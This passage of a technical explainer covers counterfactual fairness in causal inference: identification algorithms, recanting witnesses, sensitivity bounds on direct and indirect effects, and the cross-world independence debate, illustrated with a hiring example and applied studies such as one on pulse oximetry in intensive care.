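3. It adds the counterfactual ancestors, here only Z, and splits the result by c-component. The parts are P(Y_{a1,m,z}=1), P(M_{a0,z}=m) and P(Z=z).
4. It checks each part for consistency and then tries the data sets in turn, leaving out any experiment that sets a variable in that part.
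5. It multiplies the parts and adds up the products. If any part is inconsistent, or no data set determines it, the algorithm reports failure.

In the fourth step, the records supply P(Y=1 | a1, m, z) and P(z). To find P(M_{a0,z}=m), the algorithm uses a procedure by Tian and Pearl that starts with the c-component containing M and discards variables that do not affect M. In the records, that c-component also contains A. Since A affects M, the procedure cannot discard it and fails. In the experiment, random assignment has removed the hidden link, so M is on its own and the part equals P(m | z, do(a0)). The answer is:

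P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=1) = Σ_{m,z} P(Y=1 | a1, m, z) · P(m | z, do(a0)) · P(z)

A second version of the algorithm handles conditional queries. It first sorts the variables into groups that share ancestors or hidden common causes, ignoring connections that the condition already cuts off. Groups that do not contain a variable whose probability we want appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. If we restrict the nested term to members of a0, nothing cancels, because region connects all the variables. But the condition brings A into the product. The part that required an experiment becomes P(M_{a0,z}=m, A_z=a0), which the records determine. Finally, the algorithm divides by the probability of the condition, which gives 0.45 as before. (In the paper's own worked example, the final formula omits this division.)

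Cancelling can make a conditional query identified when the corresponding joint probability is not. Keep the hidden common cause of A and M, and consider members of a0 from region Z=1 who would have acquired the qualification as members of a1. What share of them would have got the job as members of a1? The joint probability is:

P(Y_{a1,m,z}=1) · P(M_{a1,z}=m, A_z=a0) · P(Z=z), with m=1 and z=1

The middle part is inconsistent, so we cannot tell from the records how many such people there are. But that part and P(Z=z) also make up the denominator, so they cancel and leave only P(Y_{a1,m,z}=1), the hiring rate of qualified a1 applicants from the same region, which is 0.9. If the hidden common cause linked A and Y instead, the inconsistent part would include the hiring decision and could not cancel.

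### Completeness and the earlier criteria

Correa and colleagues prove that both versions of the algorithm are complete. If the algorithm fails, no other method can derive a formula from the same diagram and data, because two models fit both but give different answers.

Further assumptions can make a factor computable even when a complete algorithm fails to identify it. In linear models, for example, every counterfactual query is identified. When there are only two groups, an experiment can also make some inconsistent factors computable, because subtracting one group's contribution from the overall result leaves the other's.

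The algorithm extends one that Shpitser and Pearl first presented in 2007, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. They found the clash condition and proved their method complete, but they assumed that the results of every possible experiment were available. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) describes a software implementation of their method.

One of their examples shows how a query about several worlds can reduce to ordinary experiments. A patient took dose a0 of one drug and a known dose of another, and developed an intermediate symptom Z. How likely would a further symptom Y have been if the dose of the first drug had been a1? A hidden common cause links that dose with Y, which would normally make the query inconsistent. But in their diagram the first drug affects Y only through M, so a1 drops out of the outcome's subscript and nothing clashes. The answer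 is:

Σ_m P(Y=y, A=a0 | do(m, z)) · P(m | do(a1)) / P(a0)

This requires an experiment that sets M and Z and another that sets the first drug. Shpitser and Pearl's method stops at such a formula. An analyst who has only some of the experiments still has to find out whether the available data determine each effect. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim solved that problem for single-intervention effects in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2020). Correa and colleagues show that combining the two methods also gives a complete algorithm.

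An older and simpler test applies to effects along chosen paths. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) introduced it with the example of the AIDS drug AZT. In the paper's diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all directly affect survival, but headaches do not. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if the use of antibiotics stayed what it would have been without AZT. Answering this requires two values of pneumonia for each patient, the value under AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value without AZT for its effect on antibiotics.

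Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness. In general, the attribute affects a recanting witness along a chosen path, and the witness affects the outcome along both a chosen path and an excluded one. No set of experiments can then determine the effect. The same question about painkillers has an answer, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

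In the hiring example with two mediators, education is a recanting witness for the path A → M1 → M2 → Y but not for A → M2 → Y. Correa and colleagues call a factor that contains both M1(a0) and M1(a1) inconsistent, because the two terms set A to different values.

If there are no hidden common causes, experiments determine the effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. When hidden common causes exist, a recanting witness still rules out identification, but its absence no longer guarantees that the effect is identifiable. For example, a hidden common cause of M and Y makes the nested term in Ctf-DE inconsistent even though there is no recanting witness. The criterion of Correa and colleagues accounts for both recanting witnesses and hidden common causes.

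### A study of oxygen readings in intensive care

These conditions determine how far we can trust applied results. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied how racial differences in oxygen readings affect the use of invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate blood oxygen in patients with dark skin, which could delay treatment.

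In their diagram, A is race, with White patients as a0 and Black patients as a1. Z comprises age, gender and measures of health before admission. M1 contains laboratory results and vital signs after admission, and M2 contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate blood test and the difference between them. Y is either whether the patient received ventilation or how long it lasted. The effect along A → M2 → Y is the average difference between these two outcomes:

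Y(a1) − Y(a1, M1(a1), M2(a0, M1(a1)))

M1 has only one version, so there is no recanting witness. Without hidden common causes, the average of the nested term is:

Σ_{m1,m2,z} E[Y | a1, m1, m2, z] · P(m2 | a0, m1, z) · P(m1 | a1, z) · P(z)

The researchers applied this formula to 37,222 admissions in eICU, a database of hospitals across the United States, and 4,897 in MIMIC-IV, which covers one Boston hospital. They included stays of at least 24 hours in which a blood test followed an oximeter reading within five minutes. A positive effect means more or longer ventilation for Black patients.

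| Outcome | eICU (95% interval) | MIMIC-IV (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Received ventilation, percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of ventilation, hours | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

Zhang and colleagues found that the readings have little influence on who receives ventilation but more on how long it lasts. They also found that leaving out M1, as an earlier study of oxygen treatment did, can reverse the direction of the estimated disparity.

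The narrow intervals reflect only sampling error. In the formula, M2 depends on a0, while M1 and Y depend on a1. A hidden common cause of M2 and either of the others would therefore create an inconsistent factor, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for M1 and M2. Such a cause seems quite likely, because lung disease that the admission scores miss could affect oxygen levels, laboratory results and the need for ventilation. M2 also includes the patient's true oxygen level, so the 7.4 hours are not due only to faulty readings.

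### An automated tool

Berarducci and colleagues analyzed the Adult census data with a program called FairMind. The user names the protected attribute, the outcome, the covariates and the mediators. FairMind then calculates the effects with the formulas for the standard fairness model, and a language model writes a report on the results. When the researchers instead had a language model calculate the effects from raw data on 395 students, it got the total effect wrong and used almost three times as many tokens.

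But the formulas assume no hidden common causes except between Z and A, and the program does not check this. If something unrecorded, such as health, affects both working hours and income, the data do not determine the direct effect of gender in the first Adult analysis.

The tool also divides the indirect effect among several mediators, but its formula can differ from its definition. With two mediators, the definition uses the decision Y(a0, M1(a1), M2(a0, M1(a0))), which makes M1 a recanting witness if M1 affects M2. The formula avoids this by using Y(a0, M1(a1), M2(a0, M1(a1))) instead, where M2 responds to the new value of M1. The total indirect effect stays the same because the term that differs cancels when the contributions are added, but the separate contributions can change. In the second Adult analysis, FairMind attributes about 0.3 percentage points of the indirect effect to working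 hours and 0.8 to occupation. If working hours affect occupation, those two figures do not measure what the definition describes.

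## Bounding what cannot be computed

If a hidden cause such as family connections affects both A and Y, Ctf-DE cannot be computed from the records, because nobody has observed how members of a0 would fare if the employer treated them as members of a1. Their success rate under that treatment could be anything from 0 to 1. Their actual rate is 0.25, so Ctf-DE lies between −0.25 and 0.75, a range that includes severe discrimination against either group. An analyst must assume a limit on the strength of the hidden cause to narrow this range.

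### Sensitivity models

A sensitivity model expresses such a limit as a number, which the analyst uses to calculate how wrong an estimate could be. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) traces the approach to a 1959 study, which showed that hidden causes could not explain away the effect of smoking on cancer.

Researchers developed these models for single-intervention effects, such as the hiring rate if every applicant belonged to a1. Ctf-DE is on the third rung, so Schröder and colleagues first use the theorems of Correa and colleagues to rewrite it as single-intervention effects plus terms that they compute from the records. With two groups, this comes down to subtraction. Suppose an intervention puts all applicants from region z in group a1 and gives them qualification m. Their hiring rate would be a weighted average of the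 rates for the two groups, and the records already contain the rate for a1. The rest belongs to a0:

P(Y_{a1,m}=1 | a0, z) = [P(Y=1 | z, do(a1, m)) − P(a1 | z) · P(Y=1 | a1, m, z)] / P(a0 | z)

The only unknown on the right is the single-intervention effect, so limits on that effect become limits on the third-rung quantity on the left.

For two groups, the usual choice is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It compares the odds that a person belongs to a1 before and after we learn the value u of the hidden factor:

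1/Γ ≤ odds(a1 | z, u) / odds(a1 | z) ≤ Γ

In region Z=0, a quarter of the applicants belong to a1, so the odds are 1 to 3. Γ = 2 means that the hidden factor can at most double or halve these odds. The probability of belonging to a1 could then be as high as 40% for the best-connected applicants and as low as 14% for the worst-connected. The odds for two applicants from the same region can therefore differ by up to a factor of four. Γ = 1 means that the hidden factor is unrelated to group, so there is no hidden common cause. The model does not limit how strongly the factor affects hiring.

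Frauen and colleagues generalise the model to several groups, continuous attributes and mediators. Their version compares how common a hidden type u is among people who are in group a with how common it would be if an intervention put everyone there:

1/((1 − Γ)q + Γ) ≤ P(u | z, a) / P(u | z, do(a)) ≤ 1/((1 − 1/Γ)q + 1/Γ)

Changing people's group does not change their hidden type, so P(u | z, do(a)) is the share of type u among all applicants from the region. The analyst chooses a weight q between 0 and 1, and setting q to P(a | z) gives the marginal model again. For a1 in region Z=0 with Γ = 2, the limits are 0.57 and 1.6, which are 14% and 40% divided by the average of 25%. A weight closer to 1 tightens the limits, which is useful when the analyst knows that the hidden factor hardly matters for certain people. M and Y each have their own Γ because one hidden factor may link A to M and another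 may link A to Y.

Neither paper allows a hidden common cause of M and Y. (The definition in Schröder and colleagues also lacks the "1 −" in the upper limit. Read literally, the upper limit would be below the lower one at Γ = 1.)

### The direct effect at different values of Γ

We can use Bayes's rule to turn the limit on odds into a limit on the make-up of the groups. Within a region, any hidden type is between 1/Γ and Γ times as common in a0 as in a1.

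Let p be the hiring rate of a1 applicants with qualification m from region z, P(Y=1 | a1, m, z). Applicants whom the employer would hire on these terms make up a share p of a1, so they make up at most Γp of a0. Applicants whom the employer would turn down make up 1 − p of a1, so they make up at least (1 − p)/Γ of a0. Both limits apply, and the same reasoning in reverse gives the lower end. If the employer treated members of a0 with the same qualification and region as members of a1, their hiring rate would therefore lie between

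max(p/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − p)) and min(Γp, 1 − (1 − p)/Γ).

For Γ = 2, the hiring example gives:

| Z | M | Share of a0 | Rate in a1 (p) | Lowest rate for a0 | Highest rate for a0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Weighting the rows by their share of a0 gives a nested term between 0.27 and 0.70. Subtracting the actual hiring rate of 0.25 leaves a Ctf-DE between about 0.02 and 0.45. Other values of Γ give these ranges:

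| Γ | Lowest Ctf-DE | Highest Ctf-DE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.06 | 0.57 |
| no limit | −0.25 | 0.75 |

An analyst who cannot name a plausible Γ can raise it until the range includes zero, as Schröder and colleagues suggest. In the hiring example this happens at about 2.15. A hidden cause weaker than that could change the size of the direct effect but could not account for all of it.

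Whether 2.15 is large depends on the setting, and we can judge it by comparison with a recorded variable. The odds of belonging to a1 are even overall, but 3 to 1 in region Z=1 and 1 to 3 in region Z=0, so region changes the odds by a factor of three. If family connections were as closely related to group as region is, they could account for the whole direct effect. The evidence of direct discrimination is therefore convincing only to someone who believes that family connections are clearly less related to group than region is.

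### Worst cases that cannot occur together

Schröder and colleagues describe their bounds as sharp, meaning that no narrower range would cover every model that satisfies the assumptions. The range for Ctf-DE in the table for Γ = 2 is sharp. For example, all four lowest rates can occur in one model. Suppose the employer hires the best-connected members of a1 first, and the best-connected two thirds of a1 have counterparts in only one third of a0. Each of the four rates for a0 is then as low as Γ = 2 permits.

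But the claim is wrong for the indirect effect. Ctf-IE is the nested term minus P(Y_{a1} | a0), and both contain the same four unknown hiring rates, with different weights. At Γ = 2, the nested term is between 0.27 and 0.70, and P(Y_{a1} | a0) is between 0.40 and 0.79. The published formula combines the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other, which would give a Ctf-IE between −0.52 and 0.30 in the hiring example.

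No model can produce either extreme, because it would need the same hiring rate to be at its highest and its lowest at once. In any one model, Ctf-IE depends only on how much the qualification helps members of a0 whom the employer treats as a1. They are 40 percentage points less likely to have the qualification than they would be in a1, and three quarters of them come from region Z=0. With D0 and D1 for the difference that the qualification makes to the hiring rate in the two regions:

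Ctf-IE = −0.4 × (0.75 × D0 + 0.25 × D1)

From the table, D0 lies between −0.20 and 0.70, and D1 between 0.05 and 0.70. Ctf-IE therefore lies between −0.28 and 0.06, a range less than half as wide. Both ends occur in models that Γ = 2 permits.

Bounds that are too wide still contain the true value, although they can hide an effect that the data would reveal. A more serious problem is that one term of the published formula for the direct effect weights regions by their share of all applicants, when it should use their share of a1 applicants. In the hiring example, this gives a Ctf-DE of 0.27 instead of 0.20, even at Γ = 1.

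The formula also combines the upper limit for the outcome Y with the possible distribution of the mediator M that puts the most probability on high values. This gives the maximum only if higher values of M make the outcome more likely. If they make it less likely, the analyst has to use the distribution that puts the least probability on high values.

### Training predictors with the bounds

In experiments presented in 2024, Schröder and colleagues used their bounds to train small neural networks. The training minimised prediction error while keeping the largest possible size of each effect below a threshold. They compared this "robust" network with a standard one that ignored fairness and a "naive" one that limited the effects while assuming no hidden common causes.

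Their artificial datasets each contained 20,000 people with four yes-or-no variables and one hidden factor, which affected either A and Y or A and M. For one dataset with a hidden cause of A and Y, they report these ranges, averaged over five runs:

| Network | Ctf-DE | Ctf-IE | Ctf-SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Naive | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
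| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

The robust networks predicted less well than the standard ones, as measured by ROC AUC. This is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On the dataset in the table, the AUC fell from 0.82 for the standard network to 0.76 for the robust one, and on another dataset it fell from 0.80 to 0.52. A network that is hardly better than guessing may give everyone similar predictions, which makes small effects easy to achieve. With a hidden cause of A and M, the AUC was between 0.86 and 0.92 for the standard networks and between 0.69 and 0.74 for the robust ones.

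The AUC scores do not use the bounds, although the robust networks were trained with them. The ranges in the table come from the published formula, so if the code follows the paper, they are affected by the formula's errors.

The range for the direct effect is also unnecessary for a network. The network's prediction depends only on the values of A, M and Z it receives, so we can take each a0 member's record, change the group to a1, keep the qualification and region the same, and compare the two predictions. The average change is the network's Ctf-DE, whatever hidden causes exist.

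The formula gives a range because it bounds one term of a subtraction and treats the other as known. But both terms contain the same unknown, the qualifications that members of a1 would have had in a0, and it cancels. Suppose a program made the decisions in the hiring example by the usual rule, and A and M had a hidden common cause with Γ = 2. Even with the correct weights, the formula would give a Ctf-DE between 0.13 and 0.31, although it can be computed from the records as 0.20. The indirect and spurious effects still need bounds here, because nobody has observed the qualifications that members of a0 would have had in a1.

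The design is also a weak test of robustness to hidden causes. The researchers varied the "confounding level" from 1 to 4, but in the equations as printed, this number is the hidden factor's average, and the factor's variance is always about 0.02. At every level, a typical difference from the average therefore changes a person's odds of belonging to a1 by only about 15%. The levels mainly change how common each group and outcome is, not how strong the hidden cause is.

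The researchers also trained networks on an American survey of prisoners to predict sentences for drug offences. They used race (white or non-white) as A and criminal history as M, and treated citizenship and relatives' imprisonment as hidden causes. The standard network predicted much longer sentences for non-white prisoners. The robust network, trained with Γ = 2, predicted similar sentences for both groups, but its mean squared error was about 5.0, compared with 3.2 for the standard network. Raising Γ from 1 to 4 increased the error only slightly, so most of the loss in accuracy probably came from requiring fairness at all. The true effects are unknown, so the case study cannot show whether the bounds contain them. The data also cover only prisoners with sentences of at most a year, so they omit any discrimination in who goes to prison.

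### Bounds from the diagram alone

Wu and colleagues bound nested quantities without rewriting them or limiting the strength of hidden causes. When every variable has finitely many values, only finitely many functions can relate the variables. For example, if Y depends only on A and both are yes-or-no variables, there are four kinds of people: those who always get the job, those who never do, those who get it only in a0 and those who get it only in a1. A causal model is then a probability for each combination of these response functions. The method finds the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure among all the probabilities that reproduce the records. Because the search covers every model that fits the diagram, no other method can give a narrower range from the same information.

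This approach also works when M and Y have a hidden common cause, which the sensitivity models above exclude. Suppose this is the only hidden common cause in the hiring example. Some people would have the same qualification in both groups. For them, the nested decision is the decision they would get as ordinary members of a1, and the records of a1 limit how often it is favourable. The records give no information about the nested decision for everyone else, who could be up to 80% of the applicants in both regions. The resulting bounds on the Ctf-DE, −0.22 and 0.69, are barely informative.

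The computation required grows quickly with the size of the diagram. The hiring decision has three yes-or-no causes, which can combine in eight ways, so it has 2⁸ = 256 response functions. With one more yes-or-no mediator, it would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

Using neural networks can avoid the need to list the functions. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, replace each function in a causal model with a network and train two copies of the model. Both copies must reproduce the available data, but one minimizes the quantity of interest and the other maximizes it. If the results agree, the algorithm returns the common value. Otherwise, it reports failure. It would report failure on data from either of the two coin models, because Ctf-DE can be 0 or 0.5 and perfectly trained copies would disagree.

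Xia and colleagues prove that the algorithm always classifies a quantity correctly, given unlimited data and perfect training. Real training is imperfect, so they tested the algorithm on 32 combinations of diagram, data and quantity, including Ctf-DE. One version calculated the probability of every combination of values, and its running time rose steeply with the number of covariates. It also tended to return a value when it should have reported failure. The other version trained the model against a second network whose task was to distinguish the model's output from real data. This version was more accurate on average and still worked reasonably well with 16 covariates. With enough data, its estimates of identifiable quantities were consistently within 0.05 of the truth.

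In principle, the two extreme values could serve as bounds. But if training misses the true extremes, the range will be too narrow, with no sign of the error in the output.

### Sampling models that fit the records

Rho and colleagues draw a large sample of models that fit the records and calculate the fairness effects in each. They prove hidden variables with finitely many values are enough. If four yes-or-no variables form a single c-component, each hidden variable needs only 17 values. The algorithm starts with random functions. In each round, it assigns every person a hidden value that fits her record, updates the functions and draws new probabilities for the hidden values. The researchers discarded the first 2,000 rounds and kept the next 4,000. In a simulation with 50,000 people, the middle 95% of the sampled values included the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

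On the COMPAS reoffending scores, the 95% intervals had very different widths:

| Attribute | Effect | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Race | spurious | 0.04 |
| Age | direct | 0.24 |
| Age | spurious | 0.42 |
| Sex | indirect | 0.23 |

The interval for race is narrow because the effect can be computed from the records, so it does not show that the method can tightly bound an effect that cannot. In the diagram, which the researchers derived partly from the data with a causal discovery algorithm, race has no causal path to the score. The spurious effect therefore equals the observed gap of 0.25. The interval's width of 0.04 reflects uncertainty from the limited number of records and from the sampling.

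The interval for the direct effect of age among younger defendants runs from −0.235 to 0.001. The researchers interpret this effect as negative, but the interval includes zero. For all defendants, the interval for the direct effect runs from −0.004 to 0.098, which is mostly above zero.

Even with unlimited data, the true model may be among the 5% that these intervals leave out, so they are not worst-case bounds. When two models fit the records equally well, how often each appears in the sample relative to the other depends on the prior probabilities that the researchers chose. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled values, which may require many more samples.

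The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Assumptions beyond the diagram | Main computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | a limit Γ, and no hidden cause of M and Y | low once the probabilities are known | a range that widens with Γ |
| Wu and colleagues | none | each extra yes-or-no direct cause squares a variable's number of response functions | the full range that the records allow |
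| Rho and colleagues | prior probabilities for functions and hidden values | thousands of passes through the data | an interval that can be narrower than the full range |
| Xia and colleagues | successful training | training two sets of networks | one value or a report of failure |

### How many people a path harms

Even without hidden common causes, the records cannot determine how many people in a0 lose or gain a job because of how the employer treats their group. Ctf-DE is 0.20 in the hiring example, but this is a net figure. It could mean that 20% of a0 lose a job because of this treatment and nobody gains one, or that 30% lose one and 10% gain one.

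Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, bound the share of people whom a treatment harms along each path. They assume no hidden common causes, so the distribution of each nested outcome is identified. But harm depends on two outcomes for the same person, and no experiment reveals both. In a yes-or-no hiring decision, 45% of a0 members would get the job if the employer treated them as a1, and 25% actually get it. The share who would get the job only if treated as a1 is then at most 45% and at least 45% − 25% = 20%.

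Yan and colleagues narrow such ranges by calculating them separately for each group of people with the same covariates and then averaging, which lowers the upper limit here to 42%. For direct harm, both decisions concern a person with the same qualification, so we can also group people by qualification, which lowers the upper limit to 36%. With the functions from the start of the hiring example, the true share is exactly 20%, because treatment as a1 lowers the threshold for everyone.

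Counting the people a treatment harms can reveal harm that the average effect does not show. In a simulation by Yan and colleagues, the average direct effect was clearly beneficial, yet the treatment directly harmed 41% of people, with true bounds of 22% and 45% on that share. Indirect harm affected 22%, with much wider bounds of 18% and 80%. The shares harmed through separate paths do not add up to the total share harmed. For example, the treatment as a whole harms nobody if the direct path harms half the population, the indirect path harms the other half, and each path exactly offsets the other's harm.

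They also applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers to low-income families. The outcome was adults' mental health, and the mediator was neighbourhood poverty. Earlier studies had found that the programme improved mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that it harmed between 32% and 46% of adults through channels other than neighbourhood poverty, and at least 27% after allowing for sampling error. They estimate that it harmed between 4% and 94% through neighbourhood poverty.

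The lottery ruled out hidden common causes of the voucher offer and mental health, but it did not determine where families then lived. If poor health before the experiment made it harder to move and worsened later mental health, M and Y had a hidden common cause. The nested distributions would then contain an inconsistent factor, and the lower limit of 27% would be unreliable.

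## What each step assumes and whether it can be checked

Each step in calculating the Ctf-DE of 0.20 for the hiring example relies on an assumption. The employer's records are enough to check some of these assumptions, but checking others would require an experiment.

| Step | What it assumes | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnesting | everyone has one value of M_{a0}, and setting M to that value has a definite result | an experiment in which two ways of giving people the same M lead to different decisions |
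| Ancestral set factorisation | the arrows missing from the diagram are absent in reality | an experiment, for example one on A that changes Z; sometimes records |
| Splitting by c-component | variables in different c-components are independent, even across worlds | within one world, an experiment on A and M; across worlds, only an experiment that changes A separately for M and for Y |
| Estimation from records | every combination of A, M and Z that the formula uses occurs | the records themselves |
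| Subtraction | there are only two groups | a list of the groups |
| Bounds | hidden causes are no stronger than Γ allows | an experimental result outside the range that Γ permits |

In a structural causal model, each person has exactly one value of M_{a0}, so unnesting is always mathematically valid, but it can still misdescribe hiring. If "qualified" covers both an evening course and a university degree, and the employer values them differently, Y_{a1,1} has no definite value until we specify which one the person has. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) points out that interventions on the mediator are not well defined in many applications.

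The records cannot refute the diagram of the hiring example, because it has an arrow between every two variables and so fits any table of Z, A, M and Y. Its main assumptions are that group does not affect region and that there are no hidden common causes. An experiment on group would refute the first assumption if it changed the share of people living in each region. Unchanged shares would not confirm the assumption, because equal numbers of people could have moved in each direction.

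Missing combinations are easy to find, but they can leave a wide range of possible values for the effect. Suppose every a1 applicant from region Z=0 had the qualification. The records would then contain no evidence of how the employer treats unqualified a1 applicants from that region. Their hiring rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and because unqualified applicants from that region make up 60% of a0, the Ctf-DE could be anything from 0.02 to 0.62. Statistical software may still produce a single figure by extrapolating from other applicants.

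Finding the rate for a0 by subtraction works only if there are two groups, so that everyone outside a1 belongs to a0. If an experiment found a hiring rate of 0.68 under do(a1), subtracting a1's contribution would give (0.68 − 0.5 × 0.75) / 0.5 = 0.61 for a0. With a third group, the same subtraction would give only an average over the two groups outside a1.

An experiment can show that Γ is too small, but not that it is large enough. With Γ = 2, unqualified members of a0 from region Z=0 would have a hiring rate between 0.15 and 0.60 if the employer treated them as a1. Three quarters of the region's applicants belong to a0, and the rate for unqualified members of a1 is 0.3. An intervention that made every applicant in the region an unqualified member of a1 would therefore give an overall hiring rate between 0.19 and 0.53. A rate of 0.60 would prove that Γ exceeds 2, while a rate of 0.40 would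 be compatible with Γ = 2 but also with a much stronger hidden cause.

### Independence across worlds

Splitting by c-component replaces P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, M_{a0,z}=m) with the product of two probabilities. This requires cross-world independence, which means that among people from the same region, the qualification a person would have in a0 must be independent of whether the employer would hire her in a1 with a given qualification. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) describes both the nested effects and this assumption as still controversial.

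In a structural causal model, the independence follows if the functions for M and Y use separate, independent background factors. A weaker model, which Robins introduced in 1986 and later developed with Thomas Richardson, requires independence only within a single world. M_{a0} must be independent of Y_{a0,m}, and M_{a1} of Y_{a1,m}, but M_{a0} and Y_{a1,m} may be related. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes the single-world model's restrictions as verifiable in principle. According to *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, independent background factors add 94 constraints to the single-world model for three yes-or-no variables that are all connected, and 32,423 for four.

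One of the earlier coin models satisfies all the single-world conditions but not the cross-world one. In that model, a separate coin determines the group, and U1 and U2 are always equal. M_{a1} and Y_{a0,m} are the same for everyone, so they are independent of every other variable. But M_{a0} and Y_{a1,1} always equal each other, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives 1/4 for the nested decision instead of the correct 1/2.

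### Why experiments on A and M cannot test it

Robins and colleagues explain that researchers could test the single-world conditions by randomly assigning people to all four combinations of A and M and comparing the results with a trial that randomises only A. If people given the qualification by the researchers were hired at a different rate from people in the same group who acquired it themselves, the qualification and the hiring decision would have a hidden common cause.

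The cross-world independence condition concerns M_{a0} and Y_{a1,m}, which researchers cannot both observe for the same person in an ordinary experiment. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, mention one exception, a crossover trial in which the person returns completely to her original state between the two conditions. That may be possible with a short-acting drug, but a person's upbringing cannot be undone and repeated under a different condition. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* points out that researchers cannot guarantee the independence by design either.

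Defenders of the cross-world assumption have argued that it is hard to imagine a realistic process that violates it but satisfies the single-world conditions. Robins and colleagues respond with a hypothetical pair of studies on river blindness. In a trial (a1), researchers randomly give some participants the drug ivermectin. Outside the trial (a0), people can buy it from local shops. The drug sometimes provokes an immune reaction that damages the eyes, and only trial participants have access to a clinic that treats this reaction. M is whether a person takes ivermectin, and Y is whether her vision is poor nine months later.

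Some people are more willing than others to accept medical treatment. Outside the trial (a0), willing people are more likely to buy the drug, but they have no clinic to use. In the trial (a1), the drug is assigned at random, but willing people use the clinic more and keep better vision. Willingness therefore affects whether people get the drug (M) only in a0, and affects their vision (Y) only in a1. An analyst who knew only A, M and Y would find no sign of a hidden common cause, even after randomising both A and M, and would get the wrong natural direct effect.

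Hiring could work the same way. Suppose members of a0 have to seek out training, which confident people do more often, while schools assign it to members of a1 by lottery. Interviewers reward confidence in members of a1 and ignore it in members of a0. Qualified members of a0 would then be more confident than qualified members of a1, so the hiring rates of a1 would not apply to them.

The usual formula can still be right on average. If confidence helps qualified and unqualified members of a1 equally, the formula is too low for qualified members of a0 and too high for unqualified ones, and these errors cancel. It is wrong on average only if the effect of confidence depends on qualification.

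Andrews and Didelez estimated how large the error could be. In their example, a genetic marker slows the walking of people who have not had knee surgery and worsens the scars of those who have. They tried 327,680 combinations of parameters that they considered plausible. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula was wrong by at most about 4 percentage points. That can be large compared with the effect. In one case the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. These results come from one family of models, so the error in a hiring process could be larger.

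### The defence from mechanisms

An advocate of structural causal models can reply that the river-blindness diagram is missing an arrow. Willingness affects both M and Y, so the diagram needs a two-headed arrow between them, and the theorems of Correa and colleagues then correctly classify the factor as inconsistent. Robins and colleagues accept that a diagram with this arrow fits the studies, but they object that it hides the useful fact that the controlled direct effect can be computed from the data despite the arrow. They add that calling a diagram "true" has no clear meaning until we say which kind of model it represents.

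Structural models offer one justification for leaving the arrow out. Pearl requires Y_{a1,m} to be independent of M_{a0} given suitable covariates, and in a structural model this follows if the decision and the qualification share no background factors. The functions in these models represent mechanisms, which Plečko and Bareinboim assume stay the same unless someone intervenes on them. If the employer decides by the same mechanism in every world, ruling out a shared factor rules it out for all worlds. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* accepts that independent factors are natural in a closed system, such as a simulation that generates one variable after another.

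This defence is most convincing when a program makes the decision. If its only inputs are A, M and Z, then Y_{a1,m,z} is the same for everyone and therefore independent of every other variable. With human interviewers, we rarely know enough about how they decide to rule out a factor such as confidence. Finding no difference in an experiment on A and M would help a little, and Robins and colleagues agree that it should make a reasonable person more confident in cross-world independence.

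Their impossibility argument covers only experiments on A and M as a whole. In Raghavan and Bareinboim's design, researchers alter real applications from a0 so that the employer believes they come from a1. In the coin model where U1 and U2 are equal, all the altered applications from qualified members of a0 would succeed, but the formula predicts that half would. The experiment would therefore refute cross-world independence. Yang and Bareinboim define graphical models for this situation, in which one mechanism receives a1 and another a0.

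*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates what experiments can establish from assumptions that no experiment can test, which concern how one person's responses under different conditions relate to each other. It lets the analyst choose these assumptions openly. In the hiring example, the choice would not affect the Ctf-DE, but it would affect the model's count of individuals who lose a job because of their group.

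### Measures that avoid the assumption

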